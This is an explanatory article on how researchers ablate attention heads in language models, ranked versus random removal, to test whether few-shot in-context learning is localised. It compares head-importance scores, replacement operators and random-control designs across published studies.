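# Removing attention heads by rank or at random: what few-shot accuracy in language models depends on

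## Attention heads, few-shot prompts and the question the experiment asks

Researchers use head ablation to find out which parts of a language model a capability depends on. Attention heads are small units inside the model that copy information from earlier words to the current one, and a large model has a thousand or more of them. Researchers switch off a few heads while the model runs and measure its accuracy on a benchmark again. For ranked removal, they score each head's importance using its behaviour, gradients or a causal test, then switch off the heads with the highest scores. For random removal, they switch off the same number of heads chosen at random.

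The experiment concerns in-context learning, in which a model does a task from a handful of solved examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Accuracy might collapse after ranked removal but hardly change after random removal. Whether that result would show that in-context learning is located in the top-ranked heads depends on how heads fit into the model and on what the accuracy figure measures.

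### Inside a transformer layer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. In OPT-66B, an open 66-billion-parameter model from Meta, the vector has 9,216 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the total into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

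A layer contains a block of attention heads followed by a feed-forward block. The feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately, and only the heads also use the vectors of earlier tokens. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out this difference formally. Information from the solved examples can therefore reach the end of the prompt only through attention heads, which makes them the obvious thing to remove in a study of in-context learning.

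An attention head computes a query from the current token's vector, and a key and a value from the vector of every token up to and including the current one. It compares the query with each key, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The head then averages the values using those weights, and an output matrix converts the result back to the width of the residual stream. For example, if a prompt ends in "Sentiment:" and a head puts most of its weight on the word "Positive" after an earlier review, the head adds mostly information about that earlier label to the stream at the end of the prompt.

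Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the attention block in layer $l$, at token position $i$, as a sum over its $H$ heads:

$$\mathrm{Attn}^{l}_{i}=\sum_{h=1}^{H} o^{l,h}_{i},\qquad o^{l,h}_{i}=\sum_{j\le i} a^{l,h}_{i,j}\;x^{l-1}_{j}\,W^{l,h}_{V}\,W^{l,h}_{O}$$

$$a^{l,h}_{i}=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x^{l-1}_{i}W^{l,h}_{Q}\,\bigl(X^{l-1}_{\le i}W^{l,h}_{K}\bigr)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

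Here $x^{l-1}_{j}$ is the residual stream at token $j$ before the layer, and $X^{l-1}_{\le i}$ stacks those vectors for all tokens up to $i$. The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ produce the query, key and value, $W_O$ is the output matrix, and $d_h$ is the width of a head (128 in OPT-66B). The term $o^{l,h}_{i}$ is the output of one head. With $m^{l}_{i}$ for the output of the feed-forward block, the layer as a whole comes to one line, in the form that *From Concepts to Components* (2025) uses:

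$$x^{l}_{i}=x^{l-1}_{i}+\sum_{h=1}^{H} o^{l,h}_{i}+m^{l}_{i}$$

(The equations leave out a normalisation step that rescales the stream before each block.)

Engineers usually lay the results of all heads end to end and multiply them by one large output matrix, which makes the heads look inseparable. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting this matrix into one slice per head gives exactly the sum above, so a researcher can delete one head's term and leave every other head in that layer untouched. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, did this in OPT-66B by setting the head's result to zero. The head's query, key and value matrices and its rows of the output matrix then have no effect.

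Removing a head leaves the other heads in its layer unchanged, but the feed-forward block that follows and all later layers receive a different input and compute different outputs. A fall in accuracy therefore combines the loss of the head's own contribution to the answer's score with the effects of these downstream changes. The downstream changes can also hide damage, because later components can compensate for a missing head, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) note in their review of such experiments, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*.

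Most current large models use grouped-query attention, according to *HydraHead* (2026). *GQA* (2023) introduced this design, which divides a layer's heads into groups. Each head has its own query, but all the heads in a group share one set of keys and values. A researcher can still remove a single head, because each head has its own attention weights and its own term in the sum.

### How many heads 1% is

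In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) removed 1% and 3% of the attention heads in two open models. Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all, so the removals were about 10 and 31 heads. The smaller removal averages fewer than one head for every three layers. InternLM2-20B has 48 layers of 48 heads, or 2,304 in all, so the removals were about 23 and 69 heads.

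OPT-66B is larger still, with 64 layers of 72 heads each, or 4,608 heads in total. These heads hold 21.7 billion of the model's 66 billion parameters, or roughly 4.7 million each. A single head is a small fraction of the model but is still large, and it may do more than one job.

### Few-shot prompts and how to score them

A few-shot prompt consists of solved examples followed by an unsolved one. Bansal and colleagues illustrate the idea with a line that pairs dogs with "bark" and lions with "roar" and then stops after "ducks", where the model should continue with "quack". Benchmark prompts have the same structure with more text around it. This one follows the layout that Crosbie and Shutova use for film reviews, with invented reviews:

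```
Decide whether each review is positive or negative.

Review: a warm, quick-witted comedy
Sentiment: Positive

Review: two hours of people shouting in corridors
Sentiment: Negative

Review: the young cast is a pleasure to watch
Sentiment:
```

The shot count is the number of solved examples in the prompt, two in this case. A zero-shot prompt contains the instruction and the question but no examples. Bansal and colleagues ran their tasks with zero, one and five examples. Crosbie and Shutova mainly report ten-shot accuracy on the standard benchmarks, along with zero-shot and five-shot figures. They draw the examples from a benchmark's training set and the questions from its validation set, and average the results over three random choices of examples.

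Both groups used modified versions of the Language Model Evaluation Harness, open testing software from the research group EleutherAI. Crosbie and Shutova used its multiple-choice method, which compares the log probability of each permitted label word as the continuation of the prompt and picks the label with the highest. The model never writes an answer freely. If "Positive" has a probability of 20% and "Negative" 5%, the answer is "Positive", even though the remaining 75% is on other words.

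Under this scoring, accuracy changes only when an ablation changes which label is more probable on some question. An ablation that lowers the probability of both labels in equal proportion leaves accuracy unchanged, and on an easy task the margin between the labels can shrink a good deal before accuracy changes. A model missing so many heads that it could no longer write a sentence would still score around chance, not zero.

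### The benchmarks

Six of the nine benchmarks come from SuperGLUE, a collection of English-language tests (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). Three of the six test reading comprehension. BoolQ pairs a Wikipedia passage with a yes/no question from a Google user, such as whether Barq's root beer is a Pepsi product. MultiRC supplies a paragraph, a question and several candidate answers, and the model judges each candidate true or false. The questions require facts from more than one sentence. In ReCoRD, the model reads a news article and fills in a missing name in a sentence about it, choosing from the names in the article.

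RTE tests whether one text entails another. A report that Christopher Reeve's widow has died of lung cancer does not entail that Reeve had an accident, so the correct answer is no. WiC tests whether a word has the same sense in two contexts, such as "board" in "room and board" and in a sentence about nailing boards across windows. WSC tests whether a pronoun refers to a given noun phrase.

The remaining three are not part of SuperGLUE. SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. SUBJ is the task of separating sentences that express an opinion from those that do not. ETHOS is a hate-speech detection task on online comments.

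| Benchmark | What the model decides | Evaluation items | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer to a yes/no question on a passage | 3,270 | 50% |
| MultiRC | Whether a candidate answer is true | 4,848 | 50% |
| ReCoRD | Which name is missing | 10,000 | Varies with the number of names |
| RTE | Whether the premise entails the hypothesis | 277 | 50% |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense twice | 638 | 50% |
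| WSC | Whether a pronoun refers to a noun phrase | 104 | 50% |
| SST-2 | Positive or negative review | 872 | 50% |
| SUBJ | Opinion or not | Not stated | 50% |
| ETHOS | Hate speech or not | 20% of the dataset | 50% |

The SuperGLUE sizes are for the validation sets listed in the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. The SST-2 figure comes from the TensorFlow page for GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor. Wang and colleagues list 953 answers for MultiRC, but the released validation set has 4,848. Crosbie and Shutova give no count for SUBJ, and for ETHOS they say only that they set aside a fifth of the data for evaluation.

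Random guessing between two answers scores about 50%, but a damaged model may instead give the same answer to every question. Wang and colleagues found that always choosing the more frequent answer on the test sets scores 62.3% on BoolQ and 65.1% on WSC, but almost exactly 50% on RTE and WiC. A model that always gives the same answer would therefore score about 62% or 38% on BoolQ, depending on the answer. On ReCoRD, choosing the name with the most word overlap with the other options, without using the article, is correct 32.5% of the time.

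The size of a test set matters as much as its chance level. One question on WSC is worth almost a full percentage point, so a two-point difference there amounts to about two questions. At an accuracy of about 75%, the standard error from the sample of questions alone is around 4 points on WSC and 2.6 on RTE, but only 0.8 on BoolQ. Ranked and random removal are tested on the same questions, which can cancel part of this error when the two are compared.

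The two studies overlap only partly. Crosbie and Shutova use seven of the nine benchmarks, while MultiRC and ReCoRD are among the 14 tasks that Bansal and colleagues use. On MultiRC, Bansal and colleagues found low accuracy even with every head in place, which leaves little room for an ablation to lower it.

### Localised or distributed

The experiment measures the gap, which is accuracy after random removal minus accuracy after ranked removal of the same number of heads, in percentage points. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly when intact, 77% after losing ten random heads and 60% after losing the ten top-ranked ones, the gap is 17 points. Random removal measures how much accuracy falls when the model loses any ten heads, and the gap is the additional fall from losing the top-ranked ten.

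A capability is localised if it depends on a small, identifiable set of heads, and distributed if it depends on many heads that each contribute a little. A real capability may lie anywhere between these extremes.

A small loss after random removal does little to show whether a capability is localised in a few heads or spread evenly over many. If ten particular heads in Llama-3-8B carried the whole capability, a random draw of ten from the 1,024 would include at least one of them only about 9% of the time, so most random removals would do no harm. If the capability were spread evenly over hundreds of heads, losing ten would not do much harm either. Ranked removal can distinguish the two cases. It should severely damage a localised capability, provided the score picks out the right heads, but harm an evenly distributed one no more than random removal does.

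A large gap counts against an even spread, but it does not establish that the capability sits in the removed heads. A few heads may contribute more than the rest while several hundred others also matter. Removing the top ten would then reduce accuracy the most, even though the capability is not concentrated in them. Kadem and Zheng add that ablation mainly tests whether a component is necessary, not whether it is sufficient. A head may supply something that in-context learning needs, as a power cable does for a lamp, while other components perform most of the computation.

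A small gap between ranked and random removal is also hard to interpret. If two heads do the same job, removing one changes nothing, and the capability looks distributed even though it depends on only those two heads. A poor importance score has the same effect because it ranks the wrong heads highest, which makes ranked removal nearly random.

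## Scores used to rank heads

Removing heads by rank is only as informative as the score used to rank them. Researchers have used at least five kinds of importance score. Some estimate how much worse a model would perform without a head, while others describe what the head does, whether or not the model depends on it. The scores also vary widely in how much compute they require.

| Score | A high value means | Model runs needed |
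|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Accuracy falls when this head alone is missing | A full benchmark evaluation for every head |
| Gradient | The loss is sensitive to the size of the head's output | One forward and one backward pass over the data |
| Prefix matching | On repeated random tokens, the head attends to what came next last time | A few sequences, no task data |
| Function vector (FV) | The head's usual output helps restore the right answer in a scrambled prompt | One run for every pairing of a head with a prompt |
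| Sparse regression | Accuracy tends to be lower in random removals that include the head | A few hundred evaluations in total |

### Removing one head at a time

The most direct score is the accuracy a model loses when a researcher removes one head and leaves all the others in place. For a model $M$, a benchmark $D$ and a head $h$:

$$I^{\mathrm{one}}_h=\mathrm{Acc}(M,D)-\mathrm{Acc}(M_{\setminus h},D)$$

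A negative score means that the model does better without the head. The method requires a lot of computation. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads and BoolQ has 3,270 questions, so scoring every head takes about 3.3 million prompts. Bansal and colleagues scored the 64 feed-forward blocks of OPT-66B this way but judged the method infeasible for the model's 4,608 heads.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, tested a smaller model that translates English into French. They individually removed each of the 96 heads in the encoder, the part that reads the English sentence. Only 8 removals changed translation quality significantly, and half of those improved it. At the 1% significance level they used, chance alone would produce about one significant change.

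Most heads therefore score close to zero, and their order depends heavily on noise, especially on a benchmark as small as WSC. Redundancy is a more fundamental problem, because two heads that do the same job both score zero, so neither ranks near the top.

### The gradient score

Michel and colleagues also proposed a much cheaper score. They multiply each head's output by a mask variable $\xi_h$, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the head is gone. They then ask how fast the loss, a measure of the model's error, changes as $\xi_h$ moves away from 1:

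$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

Here $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output on input $x$, $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the loss, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over inputs. The second form follows from the chain rule. A forward pass gives the outputs of all heads, and a backward pass gives the gradient of the loss with respect to each output. These two passes are enough to score every head, because the score multiplies each output by its gradient.

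Taking the absolute value keeps effects of opposite sign from canceling. If a head lowers the loss by 0.4 on one question and raises it by 0.4 on another, the plain average is zero, while the average of the absolute values is 0.4. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) uses the same score for transformers trained on tables, computing it in batches and adding up the results. Opposite signs within a batch still cancel if the code sums over the batch before taking the absolute value.

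Michel and colleagues also rescale the scores so that each layer's scores have the same overall size. As a result, a head can rank high even if no head in its layer matters much.

Bansal and colleagues adapted the score to few-shot prompts by computing the loss only on the answer. With $x$ for the prompt, including any solved examples, and $y$ for the correct answer of $T_y$ tokens, the loss is:

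$$\mathcal{L}(y\mid x)=-\frac{1}{T_y}\sum_{j=1}^{T_y}\log p\,(y_j\mid x,\,y_{1:j-1})$$

A single forward and backward pass over a dataset scores all 4,608 heads of OPT-66B. Bansal and colleagues ranked the heads separately for each task and shot count, and averaged the scores over 14 tasks to get a general ranking.

The gradient is a linear estimate, accurate for a small change in a head's output but less accurate for removing the head completely. Taking the absolute value discards direction, so a harmful head can rank as high as a helpful one. The loss also differs from multiple-choice accuracy. A head that makes both label words more probable in equal proportion lowers the loss and gets a high score, but removing it would not change which label the model picks.

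Michel and colleagues found that pruning heads in gradient order preserved performance better than pruning them in leave-one-out order. This may be partly because the loss reflects small changes that do not show up in an accuracy or translation score.

### The prefix-matching score

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) introduced a score that can be computed without a task. It measures how strongly a head behaves like an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. The input is a sequence of random tokens repeated at least once. Because the tokens are random, the head must rely on the repetition instead of phrases memorized in training.

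Repeating the five tokens "cup river seven blue door" once gives ten positions, and every token from position 6 onwards has occurred before. The table shows invented attention weights for an induction head and for a head that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens available to it.

| Position | Current token | Token that followed it last time | Induction head | Even attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
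| 6 | cup | river (position 2) | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 7 | river | seven (position 3) | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| 8 | seven | blue (position 4) | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| 9 | blue | door (position 5) | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| 10 | door | cup (position 6) | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| | | **Prefix-matching score** | **0.80** | **0.13** |

Real tests use longer sequences, which push the score of an evenly attending head towards zero. Crosbie and Shutova drew 50 random tokens, excluding the most and least common 4% of the vocabulary, repeated them four times, and averaged the scores over five such sequences. In Llama-3-8B, the highest score was 0.98 and about 3% of the heads scored 0.3 or more, so these are roughly the heads they removed in their 3% test. Bansal and colleagues used 100 sequences of varying length for OPT-66B.

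The prefix-matching score depends only on where a head attends. An induction head must also copy, which means raising the probability of the token it attends to. Bansal and colleagues measured copying separately by passing random tokens through each head and checking how far its output favoured the most-attended token over the other tokens in the sequence. Many heads scored well, including heads that the gradient score ranked as unimportant. Crosbie and Shutova therefore ranked heads by prefix matching alone, which they describe as a behavioural proxy for a true induction head.

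Repeated random tokens are also very different from a film review followed by a label. A head could match similar words in real text but score poorly on random tokens, or the reverse. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) found that, in a model that processes both speech and text, much the same heads scored high on both, but how high they scored varied with the input.

### The function-vector score

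Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that carry information about which task the examples demonstrate. For each head, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on correct ten-shot prompts for one task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Record the head's output at the last token and average it over the prompts.
2. Take other prompts for the task and shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might stand next to "small". Run the model and note the probability of the right answer to the final question.
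3. Run the same shuffled prompt again, but replace this one head's output with the average from step 1. Note the probability again.
4. Average the rise in probability over all shuffled prompts and tasks.

In symbols, with $P_t$ for the correct prompts of task $t$, $\tilde p$ for a shuffled prompt, $a_h$ for the head's output and $f(\cdot)[y]$ for the probability of the right answer $y$:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_h=\frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p\in P_t}a_h(p),\qquad S_h=\mathbb{E}_{t,\tilde p}\Bigl[f\bigl(\tilde p\mid a_h:=\bar a^{\,t}_h\bigr)[y]-f(\tilde p)[y]\Bigr]$$

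If the right answer has a probability of 10% in the shuffled prompt and 14% after the replacement, the head scores 0.04 on that prompt.

Todd and colleagues used 100 correct and 25 shuffled prompts per task. They scored the 448 heads of GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, on 18 tasks, which took about 200,000 runs, each with one head's output replaced. The ten highest-scoring heads attended mostly to the answers in the examples. The sum of their average outputs is called the function vector, and the score is named after it. Adding this vector in a middle layer raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy on six simple tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, so these heads carry usable information about the task, but the vector had little effect on sentiment classification.

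Attribution patching, a gradient approximation of the full procedure, takes less computation. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared the two methods in Llama-3.1-70B and found that their top-20 lists shared 95% of their heads. The scores had a correlation of 0.98, but the complete rankings had a correlation of only 0.60. The rankings can differ this much despite similar scores because most heads have almost no effect, and their order is close to arbitrary.

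Averaging over prompts preserves information that is the same in every prompt, such as "give the opposite", but largely removes information that varies, such as which example resembles the current question. The FV score is therefore better at finding heads that identify the task than heads that copy a particular label from a particular example.

The choice of tasks also matters. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, scored heads on 26 tasks and tested the removals on 19 others, so they did not judge the heads on the tasks used to choose them.

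### Sparse regression over random removals

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, estimate the effect of every head by removing many random sets of heads rather than one head at a time. They record the model's accuracy after each removal and then identify the heads whose removal best explains the drops. If accuracy averages 70% when a head is present and 50% when it is missing, and the other removals are balanced between the two cases, removing that head has an estimated effect of about minus 20 points.

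Let $\Phi_{ij}$ be 1 if removal $i$ includes head $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $y_i$ be the accuracy after removal $i$. Bair and colleagues fit the effects $x$ with Lasso, a form of linear regression:

$$\hat x=\arg\min_x\;\frac{1}{2m}\,\bigl\lVert y-(\beta_0+\Phi x)\bigr\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert x\rVert_1$$

Here $m$ is the number of removals and $\beta_0$ is the baseline accuracy. The first term penalises a poor fit, and the second penalises large effects and pushes most of them to exactly zero. The heads with the most negative effects rank highest. Bair and colleagues got more stable results when they arranged the sets so that every head was missing about equally often.

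With 1,024 heads, they used between 100 and 400 evaluations, while leave-one-out needs 1,024. A full greedy search needs about 5,120 to find five heads, because each time it finds and removes the most damaging head, it tests all the others again.

The saving depends on two assumptions: only a few heads matter for the task, and the effects of removing several heads roughly add up. Redundant heads violate the second assumption. If each of two heads can compensate for the loss of the other, accuracy falls only when a randomly removed set contains both, and a model that adds individual effects cannot represent this. The sparsity penalty also tends to produce a short list of heads even when the true effects are widely spread, so a short list alone is not evidence that the capability is localised. Bair and colleagues check their lists by removing the heads and measuring the drop in performance.

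### Describing a head and estimating its removal cost

The leave-one-out, gradient and sparse-regression scores all estimate what the model would lose without a head. Prefix matching describes where a head attends. The FV score measures the effect of adding a head's output when the model is given a scrambled prompt. Ranked removal takes heads away when the prompt is intact, so a head with a high FV score can still be dispensable.

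A striking attention pattern does not guarantee that removing a head will have a large effect. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) examined a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Two heads in the transformer's first layer concentrated their attention to almost the same degree, but only one of them had a large effect when removed.

Scores based on what a head writes to the residual stream can mislead in the same way. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a classifier that detects prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a model's input. They scored each head by multiplying its push towards one of the two classes by its share of the residual stream, which requires no gradients or head removals. When they removed the six heads that pushed hardest towards correct detections, the classifier missed 257 more attacks out of about 10,000. They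 attribute the small effect to other heads compensating.

Descriptive scores are still much better than chance at finding heads that matter. For each of nine tasks, *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) selected the ten heads, out of 1,024, with the highest scores for routing information. Depending on the model version and the intervention, between 31 and 46 of these 90 selections were among the 100 heads with the largest measured effect on the loss. Random selection would give about nine, but around half or more of the selections were outside the top 100.

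### How far the rankings agree

Yin and Steinhardt compared prefix-matching and FV scores in twelve models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. In seven models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. In the other five, the overlap between the two top groups was between 5% and 15%. Four of the twelve are so small that 2% is three heads or fewer, so a lack of overlap there would mean little. In a model with 1,024 heads, 2% is about 20 heads, and an overlap of 5% to 15% is one to three heads.

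The two scores are still related. In most of the models, the top FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile of prefix-matching scores, and the top prefix-matching heads ranked equally high on the FV score. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is a rank between about 50 and 100. Removing the top 1% by prefix matching would therefore miss most FV heads, but removing the top 10% would include many of them. Yin and Steinhardt confirmed that the two sets of removed heads overlap more as they grow. The overlap makes it harder to attribute a loss of accuracy to one kind of head, although removing each kind does affect few-shot accuracy differently.

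Two scores can also pick out different heads for the same task. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared FV scores with a descriptive score, which is high when a head's output is similar for prompts about the same concept, such as "opposite", even when the prompts differ in format (open or multiple-choice) or language. In four Llama and Qwen models, the top 20 heads by each score had between zero and four heads in common, so the heads that represented a concept most consistently were mostly not the ones that restored the right answer.

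A ranking made with one number of examples in the prompt is only a rough guide to the ranking made with another, even when both use the same score. Bansal and colleagues compared their gradient rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Averaged over 14 tasks, the correlation was 0.41 between one-shot and five-shot prompts, 0.39 between zero-shot and one-shot, and 0.37 between zero-shot and five-shot.

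Two rankings can have a low correlation and still agree considerably on the most important heads. In the zero-shot setting, the ranking for the reading task ReCoRD had a correlation of only 0.13 with the rankings for two common-sense reasoning tasks, COPA and Winogrande. Yet the top 30% of heads for ReCoRD included 71% of the top 30% for COPA and 76% of the top 30% for Winogrande, compared with the 30% expected by chance. For ranked removal, the overlap among the top heads is more useful than the correlation, because the order of the other heads does not affect which heads are removed.

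### Why scores go stale

Researchers usually score every head once, in the intact model, and then remove heads from the top of that list. But a head's importance depends on which other heads are present. If two heads do the same job, one becomes essential once the other is gone. If a head only passes on information from an earlier head, removing it does no further damage once the earlier one is gone.

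Guo and Sheridan (2026), in *Greedy-Gnorm*, observed such changes in BERT, an older language model. After they removed one head, the gradients changed both in its own layer and in others. Their method therefore recalculates the scores after every removal. With $n$ heads already gone, the score of head $h$ is the product of the average sizes of the gradients for its query, key and value matrices:

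$$S_h(n)=\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla_{W_Q^h}\rVert\cdot\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla_{W_K^h}\rVert\cdot\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla_{W_V^h}\rVert$$

The method removes the head with the lowest score, then recalculates the scores on the smaller model. It preserved accuracy better than a fixed ranking by attention entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention. However, Guo and Sheridan did not test their own score without recalculation, so the advantage could come from the score itself rather than from recalculating it.

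Bair and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they ran the leave-one-out search in a model with 1,024 heads both with a single round of scoring and with fresh scores after each removal. On school mathematics problems, removing five heads chosen from a single round lowered accuracy by 47.9 points, and removing five chosen with fresh scores lowered it by 55.4. On prompts that test whether the model will swear, the falls were 59.9 and 87.5 points. A fixed ranking can thus understate how much damage removing the same number of heads could do, which makes the gap between ranked and random removal look smaller.

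Recalculating scores after each removal takes a lot of compute when ranking every head, but ranked removal needs only the top of the list. Removing 1% or 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B would take about 10 or 31 rounds of scoring, which is practical with a gradient or prefix-matching score. Recalculation does not solve the problem of redundancy, though, because a leave-one-out search from the top of the list may never reach either of two heads that fully compensate for each other's removal.

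## Switching heads off and choosing a random comparison

A ranking determines which heads to remove first, but researchers must still decide what replaces a removed head's output and which heads to remove for comparison. Each decision can change the measured gap in accuracy between ranked and random removal.

### What replaces a head's output

Switching a head off means replacing its output in the layer's sum with another vector. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a reference set of texts. Resampling uses the same head's output on another, randomly chosen text. Yin and Steinhardt also tried inserting the output of a different head, chosen at random.

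The choice of reference texts matters for mean ablation because the average keeps whatever those texts have in common. Crosbie and Shutova used sentences from MNLI, a dataset of written and spoken English in ten genres. They joined the sentences into 500 texts of 3,000 tokens each, averaged every head's output over the texts, and cut the result to the length of the prompt. The texts contain no solved examples, so the average should contain little information about how to answer from examples.

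Yin and Steinhardt instead averaged over their few-shot tasks. This average can retain what few-shot prompts share, such as the cue that an answer comes next. An average over prompts for a single task would retain more, including which task it is. The function-vector (FV) score inserts a single-task average to restore correct answers, so replacing an FV head's output with that average would preserve much of the head's effect. Averaging over many tasks makes the task less identifiable.

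*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) uses the same names for changes to a head's attention scores instead of its output. Zero ablation sets the scores to minus infinity, so the head attends to nothing. Mean ablation sets them all to their average, so the head attends evenly to every token and still writes a blend of the whole prompt into the residual stream. Mean ablation had a weaker effect than zero ablation in the paper's tests.

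### Why zeros can exaggerate the damage

A head's output $o$ has a constant part, its average $\bar o$, and a part that varies with the prompt, $o-\bar o$. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. The average squared size of the output splits in the same way:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert o\rVert^2=\lVert\bar o\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert o-\bar o\rVert^2$$

The left side is the average squared distance that zero ablation moves the residual stream. For mean ablation, this average is only the last term, if the reference texts resemble the prompts. For resampling from similar texts, it is twice the last term, because the original output and its replacement vary independently.

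Suppose one entry of a head's output always lies between 4 and 6, with an average of 5. Replacing it with the average changes it by at most 1, but replacing it with zero changes it by at least 4. Later layers were trained on values near 5 and may never have received anything like 0, so a zero can cause errors in them even if the head's output carried no useful information about the prompt. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this explanation for why zeros do more damage. Its method cuts a model down to the parts a task needs, and it had to keep more parts when it used zeros instead of averages.

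Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing a head's output. Deletion is the loss of information that the head carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make later layers treat the prompt as a different one or put them in a state that never occurred in training. Zeros, means and resampled outputs don't depend on the current prompt, so they all delete the same information, and any difference in the damage they do comes from spoofing.

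To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant vector that does the least damage. They tested it in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the next word should be "John". They removed attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeros, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as the mean. Most of the damage under all three standard methods therefore came from spoofing. Even the mean can be a value the model doesn't normally encounter. For example, if a head outputs +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, its mean of 0 matches neither.

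The choice of replacement also affects which components look important, so a head can look important under zero ablation and much less so under mean ablation. Li and Janson compared both methods with a reference ranking. To produce it, they swapped the names in each sentence for other names and replaced the component's original output with its output on the altered sentence, which keeps the rest of the prompt intact. The ranking from mean ablation had a correlation of 0.825 with this reference, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

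Bair and colleagues found a possible example in Llama-3.1-8B. One head in the first layer attends overwhelmingly to the marker at the start of the text. That marker is always the same, so the head should write nearly the same vector whatever the prompt contains, and replacing its output with the average would change very little. Setting the output to zero, however, lowered accuracy on programming tasks by 47 points.

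Both zeros and means are useful replacements for a head's output. Zeros remove the head's contribution entirely, while means remove only the information it carries about a particular prompt. The constant part that means preserve may help the model, for example by making label words more probable at the end of every prompt. Means are usually more relevant to studying in-context learning, because the model has to infer the task from the examples in the prompt.

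### The same heads under different operators

Bair and colleagues compared the two operators on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Removing the top five heads for this task from Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by 40.6 points with zeros and by 36.3 with means. On a separate arithmetic test, the drops were 60.2 and 55.4 points. When they repeated the GSM8K experiment on four subsamples of the data, the standard deviations were 6.8 points for zeros and 5.9 for means, both larger than the 4.3-point difference between the operators. The search for the five heads also used zeros, so it may have favoured heads whose removal with zeros lowers accuracy most.

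Crosbie and Shutova compared zero and mean ablation on few-shot prompts by removing the same top-ranked heads with each method. After they removed the top-ranked 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B, ten-shot accuracy on six of the benchmarks differed by at most 2.3 points between the two methods.

The difference was larger on some of their artificial tasks. In one, the model must tell pairs such as "grape shark" (a fruit and an animal) from pairs such as "couch soldier" (a piece of furniture and a profession), using the unrelated labels Foo and Bar. With ten examples, the intact Llama-3-8B scored 99.4%. Removing 3% of heads by rank lowered its score to 79.2% when their outputs were replaced with zeros and to 69.4% when they were replaced with means, so the supposedly gentler operator did more harm. In InternLM2-20B, zeros did more harm, with a score of 85.7% compared with 89.1% for means. Neither operator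 is reliably more harmful when researchers remove dozens of heads together and measure accuracy instead of loss.

In their main experiments, Yin and Steinhardt replaced the output of each removed head with its mean. They repeated the experiments with zeros and with the outputs of other heads, and report that their findings hold under all three. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used zeros in their main experiments and reached the same conclusions when they repeated them with means. The choice of replacement alone is therefore unlikely to explain a large gap in accuracy, but it could explain a difference of a few points.

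### Where the random heads come from

The simplest random set is drawn from all the heads in the model, but the top-ranked heads tend to cluster in certain layers. In the models that Yin and Steinhardt examined, induction heads are mostly in the early-middle layers and FV heads slightly deeper. If removing any head from those layers does more harm than removing one elsewhere, part of the gap between ranked and random removal reflects depth, not the property that the score measures.

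A layer-matched control deals with this problem. If the ranked set has three heads in layer 24, Crosbie and Shutova draw three heads at random from layer 24, and they do the same for every other layer. They used this control in their experiments with means, but in their earlier experiments with zeros, they drew the random heads from any layer except the last.

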